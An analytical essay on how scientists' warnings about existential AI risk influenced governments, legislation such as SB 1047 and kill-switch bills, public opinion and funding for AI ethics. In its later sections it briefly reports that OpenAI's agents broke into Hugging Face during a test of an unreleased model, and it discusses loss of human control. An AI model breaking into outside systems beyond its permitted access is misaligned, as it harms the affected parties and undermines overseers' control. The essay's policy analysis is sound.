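Supporters of the warnings credit senior scientists with getting the public and governments to take advanced AI risk seriously, while critics blame them for drawing attention away from present harms. Both sides assume that the warnings had a large effect. For 2023, that effect is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT, which was released only months before the most famous scientists spoke out. An earlier wave of warnings is easier to study because no similar product was released around the same time.

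### Experts in place of disasters

People often learn to fear a technology from an accident, and their fear can be much greater or smaller than the damage. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody outright, yet it hardened American opinion against nuclear power. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework for such cases called the social amplification of risk. In this framework, scientists, journalists and campaigners pass on news of a hazard, and each can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public's resulting view of the danger then has its own effects, such as demands for new laws, a loss of trust, or money for new institutes.

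Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied this framework to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that users who associated AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and that the association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts' public statements, rather than actual disasters, had driven the change. They counted new institutes and a White House policy initiative among the secondary effects.

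The timing fits this explanation but does not show whose statements mattered. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, Hawking told the BBC that December that AI could end the human race, and the open letter that Russell drafted followed in January. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls people like Hawking "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who make pronouncements about another. Galanos followed their warnings from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States between 2014 and 2018, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. So prestige helped spread the concern, but much of that prestige belonged to people who were not computer scientists.

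Twitter users are also a poor sample of the public. *Tweeting AI* (2017) cites earlier research showing that discussion of AI had grown sharply since 2009 and stayed more optimistic than pessimistic, even as fears of losing control increased. In the paper's own sample of posts, expert users were more negative than ordinary ones.

Governments noticed the first wave of warnings but mostly declined to act. In October 2016 a White House committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that long-term concerns about them "should have little impact on current policy". Seven years later, 28 governments sent representatives to a summit about those concerns.

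### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

In an article relayed by OODA Loop, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven wrote that public discussion of AI had gone in about six months from chatbots that wrote funny sea shanties to systems that could cause human extinction. British policy moved just as fast. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. The extinction statement came out six days later, and Sunak told the public that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. In early June he announced an international summit on AI safety. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement's central sentence to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar* lists her lectern, the White House and Downing Street among the "surprising tables" that the question of AI risk had reached.

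The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments present, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better.

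ChatGPT is probably the main reason governments wanted a summit on AI, but it doesn't explain the agenda as well. A chatbot that writes essays raises obvious questions about jobs, cheating and copyright, and someone had to persuade ministers that it also raised a question about human control. The scientists' warnings helped persuade them, as von der Leyen's speech shows. But Sunak had met company heads before the statement appeared, so the professors were not solely responsible.

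A House of Lords committee soon called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee still thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. By contrast, the White House had set superintelligence aside almost entirely in 2016.

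The Bletchley summit also produced the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. It collects scientific evidence for governments, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and makes no policy recommendations. The second full edition came out in February 2026, with more than 100 contributing experts and the backing of over 30 countries and international bodies. It concluded, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision. It also reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

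The report's contents also bear on the distraction claim, because some present harms, though not all, lost space in the most authoritative document that the warnings helped to create. The first full edition, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, the environment and copyright. The second concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems and gave none of those four subjects its own section. It kept sections on fraud and other criminal uses, and on jobs.

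### California's SB 1047

Unlike a summit declaration, SB 1047 would have legally bound the leading AI companies. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in California in February 2024. It came directly out of the campaign about extinction, and one of its three sponsoring organisations was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and publish a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a weapon, a cyberattack or a model acting with little human oversight. No chatbot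 had done anything like this by 2024. The shutdown requirement draws much more on Russell's and Omohundro's arguments than on experience with ChatGPT.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a letter with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig that called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Other computer scientists publicly opposed it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose collection of labelled images had helped to start the deep learning boom, argued in *Fortune* that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She also thought the off switch would harm open-source AI, which academics depend on, because people would not want to build on a model that its maker might have to shut down. Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate uses and not the technology, since the same electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb. LeCun also opposed the bill. He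 and Li had interests at stake, since he worked for Meta and her start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

Wiener weakened the bill in August. He dropped a planned state agency for advanced models and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Both houses then passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He then announced that Li and two other academics would help him work out a better approach.

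Turing Award winners took opposite sides on the bill, so prestige could not settle the matter for the governor, whose state is home to most of the leading AI companies. Prestige may have mattered more in the legislature, where members could tell voters that the field's most famous scientists supported the bill. Although the bill failed, its ideas survived.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) |
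|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |

SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, became law exactly a year after the veto. Like SB 1047, it protects employees who report catastrophic risks and uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, even though Newsom had objected to SB 1047's focus on model size. The two later laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing about the danger, and omit SB 1047's requirements for an off switch and an independent check.

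### Hinton's briefing of Congress

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of three briefings and nine "AI Insight Forums", all closed, to educate senators about AI. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Congress had paid little attention to AI since then.

On 16 September 2026, Hinton attended a private briefing at the Capitol hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. The other experts on the programme were Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Hinton called the attack a "little Chernobyl". Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

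Sanders had invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The one Republican was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Kennedy said that even a 1 percent chance of machines becoming a superior, independent species would be serious, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. Stanciuc (2026) had already reported his plans for legislation the day before the briefing, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill quickly, without a normal vote, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. On the morning of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of any action before the November elections was essentially gone.

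Events influenced Congress more than Hinton did. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and eight weeks before Hinton's visit. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into the breach and wrote that Americans deserved to know the details of "AI models going rogue", IAPP reports. Neri and Cozman had found that experts were raising concern about AI risk, as disasters usually do, but in 2026 a real incident prompted the bill.

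The scientists may still have influenced how lawmakers interpreted the incident. A break-in at a software company could have led only to a computer security bill, but Lieu and Moran chose the remedy that California had debated two years before, with a similar threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Their bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee.

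In September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on company self-policing, the main federal result so far. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Russell argues that the companies themselves are now telling the government that their success could well end human life. If so, a professor's warning adds less than it did in 2015, when few executives said such things in public.

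### What the public took from it

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the Harvard event on AI risk to 70 percent after it. The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and answers given at the event can't show whether the effect lasted.

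The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, raise concern more. The American elections of November 2026 fit this view, because voters acted against data centres, which already affect electricity bills and water supplies. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll question combined AI with data centres, so it does not show how many voters were thinking about machines beyond human control.

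An advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, claims that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes the figure from the group's chief executive. Some of those voters could have had deepfakes in mind. Professional campaigners have also taken up the professors' message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to talk to their followers about human extinction. Public concern in 2026 therefore has several sources, and polls cannot separate Hinton's influence from the others.

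### Whether readers care less about present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

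Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. The headlines came from real stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits. The researchers realised that this question mixed up two things, so in later studies they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

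The table shows the average change in ratings among people who read about existential risks. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
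|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In the first study, it also made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, whatever they had read.

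The second study's fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale is the best evidence for distraction. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, but narrowly missing the usual cut-off of 0.05 is not a good reason to dismiss it. A better reason for doubt is that the third study found a small rise instead. That result's p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a drop as big as the earlier one. Half of the second study's participants were British, which might account for some of the difference. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points.

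Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated each danger separately and could give every one a nine, whereas newspapers and parliaments have to choose which dangers to cover or debate. The experiments compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, so they could not test whether such stories replace stories about present harms. They also measured concern only once, after a few headlines, while the public has heard these warnings for years.

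Hoes describes the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, treating the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A fairer reading, in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

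### Searches, grants and careers

Google searches give a rough measure of attention outside an experiment. After the warnings of spring 2023, searches for most of the best-known AI ethics researchers and organisations stayed about as common as before or became more common. A simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, controlling for general interest in AI, linked a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk to a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics". It also linked that rise to an increase of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, and 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender. Most of the other links were too weak to distinguish from zero.

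Such a model can easily attribute an effect to the wrong cause, since ChatGPT affected all these searches at once. But total searches for copyright and AI ethics both rose over the period, so attention to existential risk could at most have slowed their growth. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings. Reporters covering a frightening claim want someone to dispute it, which probably brought the critics new readers.

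Two large funders of AI ethics also kept giving. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, received $1 million over three years from Ford in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so the August awards may partly reflect decisions made before the warnings, and a gradual loss of interest would not have shown up yet. Still, the figures suggest that funding did not suddenly fall, though they don't cover public agencies with fixed budgets.

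Evidence about careers is mostly anecdotal, such as Carlini's move from privacy towards more speculative risks. A proper test would follow doctoral students from before 2023 and record what those who took up AI safety had worked on before. Without such a study, it is plausible that the warnings drew some researchers away from AI ethics, but unproven that this happened across the field.

### Laws and official agendas

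US policy in 2023 offers little evidence that concern about extinction crowded out other subjects. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and also addressed bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the whole order, including its provisions on both safety testing and present harms, for reasons unrelated to competition between them.

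California is a better test, because SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk, took up so much of the public debate there in 2024. In the 30 days before he vetoed it, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, which addressed present harms through rules on subjects such as deepfakes and the disclosure of training data. AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, died in the legislature that August. But a similar bill had also failed in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, so there is little reason to blame SB 1047.

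The clearest displacement came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, one of the main subjects of AI ethics. The institute, which had a limited staff, would instead study serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, along with crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The scientists' warnings had helped to create the institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, but ministers chose the narrower remit, at a time when the new American administration was hostile to work on bias. The new remit is a good example of a problem described by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whose research is cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented social,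 political and environmental harms.

The next American Congress will have to divide its limited time in the same way. Democrats, who won both houses in November 2026, are planning work on data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights as well as the safety of advanced models, according to Crowell & Moring. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists surveillance among the investigations they have promised. The most prominent bipartisan effort in the Senate is a narrower bill on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune have been drafting, according to Semafor. If Congress passed that bill and let civil rights bills lapse, critics would have much stronger evidence of displacement than anything from 2023. It may pass neither, since Trump said before the election that he would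 become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost.
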